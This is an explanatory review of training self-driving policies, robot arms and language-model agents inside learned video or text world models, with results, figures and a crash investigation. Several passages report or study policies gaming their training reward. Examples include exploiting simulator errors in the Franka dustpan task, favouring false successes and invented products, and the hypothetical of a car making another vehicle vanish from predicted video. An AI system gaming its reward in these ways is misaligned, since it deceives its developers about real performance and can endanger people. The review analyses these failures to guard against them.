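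Driving on real roads rules out the crudest shortcut, because a policy that ignored its own drift would leave the lane within minutes and users would notice. Subtler shortcuts could still affect unusual situations, such as a half-blocked lane at night. comma could test for them as it did with the depth estimators, by running the same policy in several separately trained world models and looking for differences, but *openpilot 0.11* doesn't report such a test.

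### What people still specify by hand

comma describes its new paradigm as relying solely on neural networks, from planning to simulating video. That is a fair description of how the policy's training data come about, but people still wrote important parts of the training and of the finished product.

During training, a hand-written vehicle model calculates how the simulated car moves in response to the policy's commands, and the world model then generates the camera view from the new position. The learned part of the simulator therefore predicts only what the cameras will see, not how the car responds to steering.

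People also chose the disturbances that the software adds to each rollout. It introduces delays and errors in the steering, accelerator and brakes, and varies the apparent slope of the road. comma considers this essential for real-world driving because it forces the policy to practise recovering from mistakes. The choice of noise determines which mistakes the policy practises recovering from. In *openpilot 0.10.3*, comma changed the noise so that each simulation starts without any disturbance, because the learned simulator required it.

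Outside the simulator, the policy chooses how sharply the car should turn and how fast it should accelerate. Separate feedback controllers convert these choices into commands for the steering motor and the pedals. Schäfer wrote that these controllers are imperfect and cause driving problems, and that comma would need reinforcement learning to replace them with learned ones.

Speed control is the largest exception to the claim of end-to-end learning. In openpilot's ordinary mode, called Chill, speed still depends on a classical lead-car policy, which detects the vehicle in front and keeps a set distance from it, according to the release 0.10 announcement. In the optional Experimental mode, the learned policy chooses the speed, and comma reports that it learned to stop at traffic lights without anyone labelling them. Release 0.11 keeps lead-car detection as a fallback alongside the learned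 policy.

That fallback depends on how the training data is filtered as well as on written rules. Until release 0.10, comma's filters discarded 78% of low-speed frames when training the network that detects the car in front. In that release, comma reduced this to 52% and found that detection of stopped cars greatly improved. It checked the change in 25 simulated approaches to a stationary vehicle.

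A lower layer of safety software compares each command with fixed thresholds. These checks are simple enough to test thoroughly. If the largest permitted steering command is 100 units, a tester can try 99, 100 and 101 instead of every possible value. The checks can stop a faulty network from jerking the wheel, but they can't make the car brake for something the network hasn't noticed. A limit on braking can even make the car less safe when the network correctly commands a hard stop.

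The last safeguard is the driver, who has to watch the road and take over when necessary. A driver-facing camera checks for distraction and drowsiness, and a later release in 2026 improved its detection of phone use. On the road, openpilot's performance therefore always depends on a policy, several written rules and a person together.

### Evidence from the road

Goff and colleagues report data from 500 users, who made 40,026 trips over about two months and had openpilot engaged for 52% of the distance. Speed control was still classical in this study, so the figures are mainly evidence about learned steering.

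The engagement figures show that the policy works well enough for people to keep using it, which no policy trained by plain behaviour cloning had managed. But they are weak evidence of safety. Drivers decide when to switch openpilot on, and probably do so more often on an easy motorway than on a confusing city street. They also switch it off or steer against it when it makes a mistake, so accidents that the policy would have caused on its own don't appear in the data. Drivers who trust the system too much would raise the engagement figures while making driving more dangerous.

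The study was also too small to measure collision rates. Tesla estimates that the average US driver goes 660,164 miles between major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). If the 40,026 trips averaged 10 miles each, openpilot would have been engaged for about 208,000 miles. An average driver would be expected to have about 0.3 major collisions over that distance. Openpilot would need to drive about 2 million miles without a major collision to show with 95% confidence that its major-collision rate was lower than the average driver's.

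Collision rates are a more direct measure than engagement, but they are hard to interpret too. Tesla reports 6,006,200 miles per major collision when its supervised driving system is engaged, nine times the average driver's figure. That is only about three times the figure for people driving Teslas themselves with the cars' active safety features on, which is 2,031,221 miles. Some of this smaller difference may come from the choice of roads, and the system's results also depend on the supervising driver. No outside body has audited the figures.

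The closest thing to independent evidence about openpilot is a federal investigation. On 21 September 2026, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 30,000 comma devices after five crashes that killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). In each case, a car with a comma device hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to those vehicles.

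The regulator has not yet found a defect, and it is unclear what was controlling the cars. As 凤凰网 points out, a device can be switched on without openpilot being in control. The car in a fatal crash in Louisiana in February 2026 was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). It hit an empty police car standing in the left lane with its emergency lights on. The crash happened a month before release 0.11, although comma had put the new driving model into a test version in January.

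We therefore can't tell from these crashes whether training in a learned simulator makes driving more dangerous. If the drivers were in Chill mode, the crashes might have come from the classical lead-car policy and had nothing to do with the learned simulator. comma warns that stationary vehicles in the same lane can affect its cruise control, and that the system has limits in hard braking. According to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes*, the investigation will check the system's status in each crash and evaluate its performance and the safeguards meant to keep cars with comma devices operating safely.

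The five crashes also don't support a reassuring crash rate, because they are only the crashes of one type that came to the regulator's attention. Over the more than 402 million miles of driving that comma claims, five crashes would be one every 80 million miles. That is about 120 times the average driver's distance between major collisions, which is far too good to believe of a system with known trouble detecting stopped cars. Even a large manufacturer can miss serious accidents. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, from Consumer Reports, recounts that Ford learned of a fatal crash involving its own assistance system from a social media post two weeks afterwards.

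### Training with rewards at Xiaomi

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car company, uses a learned world model in a way closer to Dreamer's. Its driving policy proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts their consequences, and a reward signal then improves the policy. In 1,000 simulated scenes, a policy trained this way collided in 0.4% and completed 96.3%, while another of the tested systems collided in 1.2% and completed 95.2%. These figures come from IT之家's *小米汽车世界模型 2.0 发布，已在实际业务场景中落地*, a report on the model's release in November 2026.

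A reward can capture what imitation leaves out, for example how much worse a collision is than an untidy turn. But it also reintroduces the incentive to exploit the simulator. If the policy can avoid a predicted collision by driving in a way that makes another car fade from the generated video, training will favour that behaviour. The collision figures are small counts, four scenes against 12, and if the test scenes came from the same world model used in training, they could share its errors.

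Xiaomi also uses the model to recreate real accidents and test its driving system on them. This is a better check than scenes the model invents, because investigators know how the accident unfolded. But once the policy brakes earlier or steers differently, the rest of the scene is again the model's prediction. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* describes similar tools that NVIDIA now offers other carmakers, including OmniDreams, a generative world model for rare situations. Developers most want to simulate rare situations, but they have the fewest recordings of them to check the simulation against.

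## Robot arms trained in predicted video

A driving simulator mostly has to predict how the view changes as the car moves. A simulator for a robot arm also has to predict contact, which is hard. A small error in position can decide whether a gripper closes on a cup or beside it, and the two attempts may look almost identical until the arm lifts. Several research groups still trained arms inside learned video models in 2026, because training on a physical arm requires someone to put the objects back after every attempt and watch for accidents.

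The policies in these experiments are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and produce a short series of motor commands. Developers start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it to copy recorded robot demonstrations. Further training inside a video model is meant to let the VLA practise recovering from its own mistakes.

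### Practice on generated frames

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built their world model by retraining Wan2.2, a video generator with about 5 billion parameters, to predict what a robot's camera will see after a given series of actions. An imagined rollout starts from a recorded image and proceeds a few actions at a time. A separate small network, the reward model, estimates from the generated frames whether the robot has completed the task.

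The policy learns through an algorithm called GRPO, which does without a value function. It runs a group of imagined attempts from the same starting point and compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

As in Dreamer 4, a positive advantage makes an action more likely, but here its size matters as well as its sign. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the success has an advantage of about 2.5. If four succeed, each success has an advantage of only about 0.9. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

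Rare successes therefore have the most influence, which makes sense if they are real. But suppose all eight attempts would fail on the real robot, and the video wrongly shows the gripper holding the banana in one of them. That attempt gets the full advantage of 2.5, and the policy learns to repeat a grasp that misses.

### False successes in the video

Jiang and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes. In one of their examples, the predicted video shows a successful grasp, but the same actions fail on the real robot. As in other world models, such errors build up over a rollout and become more common as the policy moves away from the recorded behaviour.

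Another cause is that people record demonstrations to teach a policy, so they mostly keep the successful ones. In those recordings, a gripper that closes near an object almost always ends up holding it, so a model trained on them tends to predict success whenever an attempt looks roughly right. *WorldGuide* (2026) calls this success bias. Dreamer 4's developers guarded against it in Minecraft by keeping selected successes out of the data used to train its predictions.

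*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias by replaying the recorded actions from 50 short real clips inside a world model. The robot had succeeded in 30 clips and failed in 20. A model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations showed success in 11 of the 20 failures. Adding the policy's own real attempts to the training data reduced this to one. The retrained model missed slightly more of the real successes, four of the 30 instead of two.

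These errors could have a large effect on training. If the same error rates held for whole attempts by a policy that really succeeds 46% of the time, about 41% of the successes in the first model would be false, compared with about 6% in the retrained model.

Near-successful attempts seem to be especially useful training data. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected attempts that failed because of small errors in the gripper's position. When the training data included these attempts, the outcome in the predicted video matched the actual outcome in 92% of test cases on one simulated task and 90% on a physical robot. Without them, the figures fell to 60% and 54%, not much better than chance.

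### Starting near the critical moment

Jiang and colleagues assume that the video model will make errors, and they designed their system, WoVR, to limit the effect. The model always receives the first frame of the attempt along with the most recent ones, which helps keep objects from drifting or disappearing. Some imagined attempts begin partway through the task, as rollouts in MBPO do. They start from recorded frames just before the point where the policy tends to fail. For example, an attempt to pick up a banana might start with the gripper already above it, so the model has to predict only the grasp.

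The system also retrains the world model once on the improved policy's attempts, as Dreamer's training loop does repeatedly. The model first learns from 1,500 attempts by the original policy, and the retraining adds 1,000 by the improved one.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on LIBERO, a benchmark of robot tasks in which a hand-written physics simulator stands in for the real environment. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each. Every method started from a policy trained on one demonstration per task and used the same 2,500 attempts per suite. WMPO, an earlier method, also trains in a video model but has no safeguards against hallucination. The table gives success rates in per cent.

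| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| Direct practice in the simulator | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

WMPO made no progress on the long tasks, where errors have the most time to accumulate. WoVR made progress on them but still failed almost two-thirds of the time.

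Direct practice did poorly here because 2,500 attempts are too few for this kind of reinforcement learning. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later version of the system, also compared training in the video model with direct practice that had no such limit. On two tasks in another simulator, training in the video model reached 93% and 92%. Direct practice reached 74% and 82% with the same number of attempts, and 95% and 99% when it could continue until it stopped improving. The video model reduces the amount of direct practice needed, but it doesn't replace an accurate environment that can be used without limit.

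Jiang and colleagues also removed the safeguards one at a time on the Spatial and Object suites, where the full system averaged 82.5%. Without the starts near critical moments, the average was 79.7%. Without the refresh, it was 77.5%, even when the world model was trained on the same number of recordings, all from the original policy. That is still 11 points above WMPO, so much of WoVR's advantage probably comes from its better video model. The training curves show why the refresh helps. Before the refresh, success could keep rising in the imagined attempts while lagging behind in the real environment, and afterwards the two moved closer together.

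Jiang and colleagues skipped the refresh on physical robots to save time. Instead, they collected attempts from several versions of the policy saved at different stages of training, so that the recordings would include a wider range of behaviour. They then tested three tasks on each of two arms, with 30 trials per task.

On a Franka arm, which is precise, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. Picking up a banana improved most, from 11 successes to 26, while opening a drawer went from 14 to 19. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, the average rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. The improvement in folding a towel, from three successes to six, could easily be luck. A stronger starting policy on the same arm improved from 34.4% to 56.7%. Training in imagination helped in every case, but the result depended heavily on the arm and on how good the starting policy was.

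### Retraining on real failures

VLAW trains its world model on a robot's real failures as well as its successes, so that the model learns how things go wrong. Guo and colleagues used a Franka arm and five kinds of task that involve a lot of contact: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping marks off a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. They began with 25 demonstrations for each. In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 real attempts per task, and a person recorded whether each one succeeded. The researchers retrained the world model on all of these attempts and used it to generate 500 imagined attempts per task. The policy then learned to copy the successful attempts, both real and imagined, but did not train on the failures.

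Average success rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, with 50 test trials per task. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 39.2 percentage points, but the results for the individual tasks imply 40.8. A policy that copied only the successes from the same number of real attempts reached 75.2%. The imagined attempts therefore added 11.6 points, and most of the improvement came from real practice.

Imagined attempts reduced the amount of real practice needed. After one round, the policy trained with them succeeded 74.4% of the time, almost as often as the policy trained without them did after two rounds, and with about 250 fewer real attempts across the five tasks. This is probably because a world model can return to the same starting point as often as needed. For example, when the robot failed to grasp a scoop in one real attempt, the researchers could generate many different attempts from the same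 first frame and look for ones that succeeded. These were useful only if they would also have worked on the real arm, so the world model's false successes had to be rare.

### Learned judges of success

Thousands of imagined attempts are too many for a person to review, so another network has to label which ones succeeded. Guo and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, a model that can answer questions about images and video. They gave it 16 frames from each attempt and asked whether the robot had carried out the instruction.

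The judge also makes mistakes. In a test on 40 attempts labelled by people, Qwen3-VL approved 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes when asked for a plain yes or no. About a third of the 23 attempts it approved were therefore failures. A policy that copies approved attempts would learn from those failures as if they were demonstrations. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues accept an attempt only if Qwen3-VL gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false approvals.

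The best threshold for accepting an attempt depends on how the policy learns. A strict threshold suits VLAW because wrongly rejecting a good attempt wastes only the computation that produced it. In GRPO, a wrongly rejected attempt counts as a failure, so training makes its good actions less likely.

Liu and colleagues built the judge into the video model instead. An extra output predicts success from the same internal numbers that produce the frames. On three tasks, its predictions matched the real outcome in 88%, 90% and 94% of cases, compared with 84%, 58% and 84% for a version of Qwen3-VL that watched the same generated video. Training this output also made the video more accurate, presumably because the network had to represent the difference between success and failure more clearly. On two simulated tasks, policies trained with the vision-language judge had success rates only about four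 percentage points lower than those trained with the built-in judge. Some errors by the judge are evidently tolerable, perhaps because they don't all favour the same wrong behaviour.

However, even a perfect judge of video can't correct a false prediction. If the generated frames wrongly show the cup in the gripper, the judge will still count the attempt as a success. A judge built into the video model may be especially likely to share its mistakes. *DreamTrue* (2026), a paper on another robot world model with a learned judge, acknowledges that the system may generate or reward physically wrong interactions when something blocks the camera's view.

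In one of Liu and colleagues' real-world tasks, a Franka arm had to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube, a motion the world model simulated inaccurately. This model exploitation became visible only when the physical robot tried the motion. The researchers added real attempts by this policy to the recordings, retrained the world model and trained a new policy from the original starting point. The new policy pushed the cube more precisely.

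The number of successes in 30 trials rose from 8 to 12 after the first round and to 16 after the second. In a second task, placing a cup on a plate, it rose from 4 to 11 and then to 15. After two rounds, the robot still failed about half the time. Even the policy that had exploited the model did better than the starting policy, so higher real success doesn't rule out exploitation.

### Down-weighting doubtful rollouts

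Another approach is to estimate how trustworthy each imagined clip is and reduce the reward for doubtful ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a network to give each clip a hallucination score, H, between 0 and 1. To create training examples, they generated clips from recorded actions and compared them with what the camera had actually seen. The target score combines four measures: the similarity of visual features, depth, the movement of objects and image quality. During training in imagination, the reward becomes

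adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × reward

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the penalties for uncertainty in MOPO, but the estimate comes from past prediction errors instead of disagreement within an ensemble.

The penalty's effect depends on the rest of the group. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed, one with H = 0 and the other with H = 1. With α = 0.3, their rewards are 1 and 0.7, and their advantages are about 2.0 and 1.2. Without the penalty, both advantages would be 1.6. But if the attempt with H = 1 is the only success, the penalty has no effect, because the attempt's reward and the group's standard deviation both fall by 30% and the advantage remains 2.5. The method therefore offers little protection when the policy rarely succeeds, which is when a single false success does the most harm.

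The score itself seems informative. People labelled 18 of 50 clips as hallucinated, and the network ranked a randomly chosen hallucinated clip as more doubtful than a sound one 94% of the time. A score based only on image quality did so 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. So a sharp, realistic picture doesn't indicate that the robot's actions would have had the effect shown.

The benefit to the policy is less certain. On three LIBERO suites, Chen and colleagues raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for their own version of WoVR without its refresh. The penalty with α = 0.3 helped on Spatial but slightly lowered the final result on Goal, where a stronger penalty worked better. On two real tasks with a G1 robot, with 20 trials each, success rose from 27 of 40 trials (67.5%) to 32 of 40 (80.0%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Chen and colleagues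 call the real-world evidence preliminary.

### Longer tasks and newer results

Zhou and colleagues applied the later version of WoVR to packing a phone into a box, a four-stage task that takes about 70 seconds. When the world model generated the whole task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated how often the robot completed the later stages. In one replay, objects drifted out of place and disappeared.

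To solve this, the researchers started imagined attempts from recordings of the beginning of each stage and rewarded only the completion of that stage. With equal practice at all four stages, success on the whole task rose from 6 to 15 out of 20 trials. When each stage instead got the share of practice it would get in complete attempts, the robot succeeded in only 4 of 20 trials. It usually reached the last stage, closing the lid with both arms, but completed it in only 4 of 18 attempts because the robot had practised that stage too little.

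The same system raised a single policy's success rate on six other real tasks from 39.2% to 55.8%, with 20 trials per task. Zhou and colleagues also compared success rates in the world model and on the real robot for two policies on each of three tasks. The correlation was 0.97, so success in the model was a good predictor of success on the robot. But a policy trained for longer inside the model might still learn to exploit the model's errors.

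In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a frozen world model, with no further robot practice, and raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. In their laptop-closing experiments, the reward rose throughout training, but the estimated success rate inside the model peaked after about ten updates and then fell. They suspect a mismatch between the new policy and the frozen model rather than a real decline, and they warn that success in the model does not directly track success on the robot.

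The opposite approach keeps the real robot working while the policy trains. In *Rollback*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) return the world model to decision points in real attempts, try different actions from each and compare the results. Meanwhile, the robot runs the latest policy, and its attempts continually correct the world model. Within eight hours of training with one robot, the policy beat the average success rate of human players at ball tossing and tabletop curling, although the demonstrations it started from were far below human level. This is strong evidence that a policy can outperform its demonstrations when real experience keeps correcting the model.

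### The remaining need for real practice

The table shows how much real data several of these systems used and how their average success on physical robots changed. World-VLA-Loop is missing because it started with 80 to 100 recordings per task, including about 50 successes for the policy to copy, and added more after the first round.

| | Demonstrations per task | Further real attempts per task | Success before and after | Test trials per task |
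|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Franka | 25 | 120 | 51.1% → 80.0% | 30 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Piper | 50–75 | 180–210 | 15.5% → 28.9% | 30 |
| Guo and colleagues | 25 | 100 | 46.0% → 86.8% | 50 |
| Zhou and colleagues, six tasks | 100 | 120 | 39.2% → 55.8% | 20 |
| Qiao and colleagues | 40–200 | 0 | 43.4% → 75.1% | 30–90 |

About 100 to 200 real attempts per task is typical. On the Franka arm, each of Jiang and colleagues' attempts lasted at most 16 seconds, so 120 of them take at most about half an hour of robot movement, plus the time to reset the scene. That is practical for a laboratory or a factory, but every new task needs its own attempts, and people hope that a general-purpose robot will handle most new tasks without this practice.

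*Dream to Remember* (2026) trained a world model once, on six hours of recorded play in which a person moved the robot arm around without a fixed task. Training the policy in that model raised its success rate on three real tasks by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points, from a starting level of 50–55%, and used the robot only for the tests. However, the starting policy had already learned from 100 demonstrations per task.

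These results provide little evidence about how the robots would handle unfamiliar objects. In most of the tests, the objects' positions changed between trials, but the studies of WoVR, VLAW, World-VLA-Loop and HaWMPO report no real trials with objects missing from the training data. When Qiao and colleagues asked their robot to pick a toy duck of a particular colour, all four colours had appeared in training. Such a test can be simple. Boyalakuntla and colleagues, for example, tried their wrench policy on two sizes of object that it had not trained on.

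People specified much of the setup, though nobody wrote rules for how to grasp a banana or fold a towel. They decided what counts as success and labelled real attempts accordingly. In VLAW's drawing task, for instance, the robot has to draw a closed curve that looks like a complete circle, with only a small gap allowed. For each task, Jiang and colleagues chose the frame at which the shortened attempts begin. Zhou and colleagues marked the boundaries between the stages of packing a phone, and Chen and colleagues chose the four measures of hallucination and the strength of the penalty.

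Parts of the simulated robot are hand-written too. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the software uses ordinary geometry to calculate where each motor command should put the gripper, and draws that position into the video model's input. It also gives the policy the commanded positions as the arm's actual state, as if the arm always reached them. This is reasonable when the arm moves freely, but if it pushes against a stuck lid, the policy receives joint positions that the real arm never reached.

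## Language-model agents trained in predicted text environments

Language-model agents search the web, order goods and operate office software, but practising on real systems is awkward. An agent that practises shopping on a live website makes real purchases, and few websites can be reset after each attempt. A second language model can stand in for the website. The agent writes an action, such as a search or a click, and the second model predicts the page the site would return. It doesn't have to simulate the contact physics that makes robot arms hard to model, but it does have to get facts right, such as which products a shop stocks.

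A language model learns by predicting how text continues. A recording of someone using a website is also text, in which the user's actions alternate with the website's replies. Engineers fine-tune the model on many such recordings, so it learns to predict each reply from the actions and replies before it. In most of these systems, the model also predicts whether the agent has completed the task, so one network is both the world model and the reward model.

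### Accuracy in five environments

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in five environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores, such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. SciWorld is a virtual laboratory, TextWorld is a family of adventure games, and WebShop imitates a shopping site. StableToolBench consists of software tools that return data on request.

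For the first four, the researchers recorded 40,000 to 70,000 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, both failures and successes. For the tools, they used 160,000 single requests and replies from a public dataset. They fine-tuned two small open models on these recordings. The table gives the percentage of each model's replies that exactly matched the real ones. For comparison, it includes a much larger model that was given only three examples.

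| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| SciWorld | 73.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 49.1 | 70.6 | 70.5 |
| WebShop | 56.7 | 79.1 | 77.2 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 48.9 | 49.3 |

The TextWorld figure understates the model's quality, because the game can describe the same thing in several ways. For example, when an agent examined a wooden door, the real game returned "it is what it is" and the model generated a description of a well-built door, a difference that has no effect on the game.

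The ALFWorld figure, however, benefited from information the agent could not see. The world model received a list of what was in every closed cupboard and drawer, so it had to track changes but not predict what the agent would find when it opened one.

Errors in StableToolBench can be more serious. In one example, the agent asked a tool for the identification codes of Japanese banks. The real tool returned existing banks, such as AEON Bank, with their codes. The model simulating the tool returned a neatly formatted list that included a "Mukamal Bank" with the code 01234567. An agent practising on such replies could learn to call the tool correctly but also learn false facts about banks.

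### The consistency ratio

High accuracy on single replies doesn't guarantee that a whole plan will work, since errors compound over a rollout. Li and colleagues therefore let agents attempt tasks inside the model, replayed the same actions in the real environment and calculated a consistency ratio:

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions ÷ success rate when the agent acts in the real environment

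GPT-4o, for example, completed 29.4% of WebShop tasks when it used the real environment. When it acted in the predicted shop, 16.5% of its action sequences succeeded on replay. The ratio is 16.5 ÷ 29.4, or 0.56. Averaged over seven agents, the ratios were:

| World model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

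The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* summarises the WebShop result as around 70%.

A ratio near 1 doesn't rule out frequent false successes inside the model. In SciWorld, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 50% of tasks according to the Qwen model, but only 36.6% of its action sequences worked on replay. More than a quarter of its successes inside the model were therefore false, and each would have earned a reward in reinforcement learning. The ratio was still 0.99 because GPT-4 Turbo also succeeded only 36.8% of the time when it acted in the real environment. These agents also weren't learning from the model, so they had no chance to discover and exploit its weaknesses.

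The ratio also depends on which agents' attempts the world model was trained on. In SciWorld, GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that often strayed from sensible plans, had a ratio of 0.49 when the world model was trained on 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o. Its ratio rose to 0.81 when the training data instead contained 1,000 attempts from each of four agents.

WebShop was the hardest of the four because its search results depend on a catalogue of 1.18 million products. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can't store all of them, and it can't infer from the agent's query which ones the shop would list. Once the results are given, the remaining pages are fairly predictable, since the agent opens a product, picks a size and colour, and buys it. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. This still requires the real search engine, but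 only for a small part of each attempt.

### What an agent learns from an invented product

One WebShop request is for men's loungewear with long sleeves and an elastic waistband, in extra large and a colour called "multi 7", for less than $80. Suppose the first result in the real shop has no elastic waistband and a suitable set appears further down. The world model has no catalogue, so it generates a plausible list of results for the query. The most plausible first result is a long-sleeved set with an elastic waistband, in the right size and colour, for $39. The agent buys it, and the model predicts that the purchase meets the request, because the description it generated matches the request.

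An example shows the effect on training with GRPO, which compares each attempt with its group's average. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, four buy the first result and succeed. The other four compare several products before buying, and three succeed while one runs out of steps. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the advantage is about 0.38 for each success and −2.65 for the failure. The average advantage is therefore about 0.38 for buying the first result and −0.38 for comparing products.

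Training on this group makes the agent compare products less often. If comparing works 60% of the time in the real shop and buying the first result works 30% of the time, an agent that switches entirely from comparing to buying the first result will halve its success rate. This can happen even if the agent doesn't remember the invented loungewear, as long as it learns that the first result is always good enough.

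### Results of training on predicted experience

Li and colleagues tested behaviour cloning, in which an agent learns by copying successful attempts. They collected 1,000 successes from the real environment and 1,000 from the world model, which was also used to decide which of its attempts had succeeded. Agents trained on the predicted attempts did about as well as those trained on the real ones in both SciWorld and WebShop. In SciWorld, combining the two sets worked better than using either alone. Behaviour cloning is more cautious than reinforcement learning because the agent does not repeatedly adapt to the world model's errors.

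The world model was also useful as a check before an irreversible step. In WebShop, the agent used it to predict the outcome of a purchase and went ahead only if it predicted success. With up to two checks per task, all seven agents improved, by between 1 and 16 percentage points. More checks did not always help. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks but reached only 25.6% with up to 50. The world model probably does better here than when simulating the whole shop because its input includes the real pages that the agent has already visited.

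*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues at Meta and several universities, 2025) went further by using reinforcement learning. Its system, DreamGym, predicts a short description of each page instead of its full code. Before each prediction, it looks up similar recorded steps and writes out its reasoning. Without this reasoning, the agent's success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 55.8%.

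DreamGym also generates new practice tasks by varying those on which the agent's results are most mixed. For rewards of 0 and 1, it measures how mixed the results are by their variance, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The variance is 0.25 for a task the agent completes half the time and 0 for one it always or never completes. This directs practice to tasks of medium difficulty, although results could also be mixed because the model scores similar attempts inconsistently.

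The table shows success rates in per cent for an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. WebArena consists of working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The reinforcement learning in the last three rows used GRPO.

| Training | Real steps used to train the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded attempts | 20,000 | 35.1 | 68.0 | 5.5 |
| Practice in the real environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
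| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| DreamGym, then real practice | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

The figure of zero real steps covers only the agent's own training. DreamGym's model learned from 3,600 recorded attempts in WebShop, 5,200 in ALFWorld and 4,800 in WebArena. At about ten steps each, that is 36,000 to 52,000 real steps per environment. Recordings have an advantage over live practice because developers can reuse them, but DreamGym saves fewer real steps than a comparison of 80,000 with 0 suggests.

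Chen and colleagues describe DreamGym as matching real practice, which slightly overstates their results. They repeated the comparison with three agents and two algorithms, making six cases in each environment. DreamGym alone did worse than real practice in all six ALFWorld cases, by 2 to 9 percentage points, and in four of the six WebShop cases. DreamGym combined with 5,000 real steps did better, beating 80,000 steps of real practice in nine of the 12 cases.

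On WebArena, DreamGym outperformed the baselines in all six comparisons, but the baselines were weak. The researchers could run only four real sessions at a time, and the benchmark's scoring misjudged some attempts. DreamGym's success rates were also low, between 9% and 15%, although the paper's text reports them as above 30%. The agent in the table completed about 15 of 165 tasks with DreamGym, compared with ten for the baseline.

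Chen and colleagues argue that a practice environment need not copy the real one in detail, as long as actions have consistent consequences and the rewards are right. They prove that a policy update will also help in reality if the predicted gain exceeds a penalty for the size of the update plus a worst-case allowance for model error, similar to the one in the simulation lemma. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10, yet a model that puts just 1% of the probability on wrong next states requires a predicted gain of more than 3.6. Shorter page descriptions leave fewer details to get wrong, but they can still include products that don't exist.

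### Larger models and fictional worlds

Alibaba's Qwen team, a leading laboratory, now trains agents in predicted text environments, at least in research. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes the team's language world models, which have 35 billion and 397 billion parameters and were built from more than 10 million recorded interactions. The models cover seven kinds of environment, including web search, command-line terminals, Android phones and desktop computers. For screens, they predict a text description of the windows and buttons instead of an image.

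Making the model larger has not stopped it from inventing facts. On the Qwen team's own benchmark, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Factual accuracy scored lowest of the five qualities measured, and web search was the hardest environment, with a best score of 37.8.

In one experiment, an agent practised using software tools in environments predicted by a world model, then took two tests with real tools. Ordinary practice lowered its score on one test from 32.4 to 31.5 and raised its score on the other from 21.5 to 24.6. The researchers then gave the world model a summary of the hidden state, such as the contents of a database, and instructions about which errors to introduce and what would count as success. After practice with these additions, the agent scored 36.1 and 33.8. Much of the benefit therefore came from the supplied information and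 instructions rather than from what the world model had learned.

For web search, the Qwen team limited the harm from invented facts by using fictional settings. They generated 1,000 of them, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029. Ordinary database queries supplied the correct answers, and the world model wrote the search results and web pages. The agent couldn't answer from memory, so it had to search, and it had less reason to mistake an invented fact for a real one.

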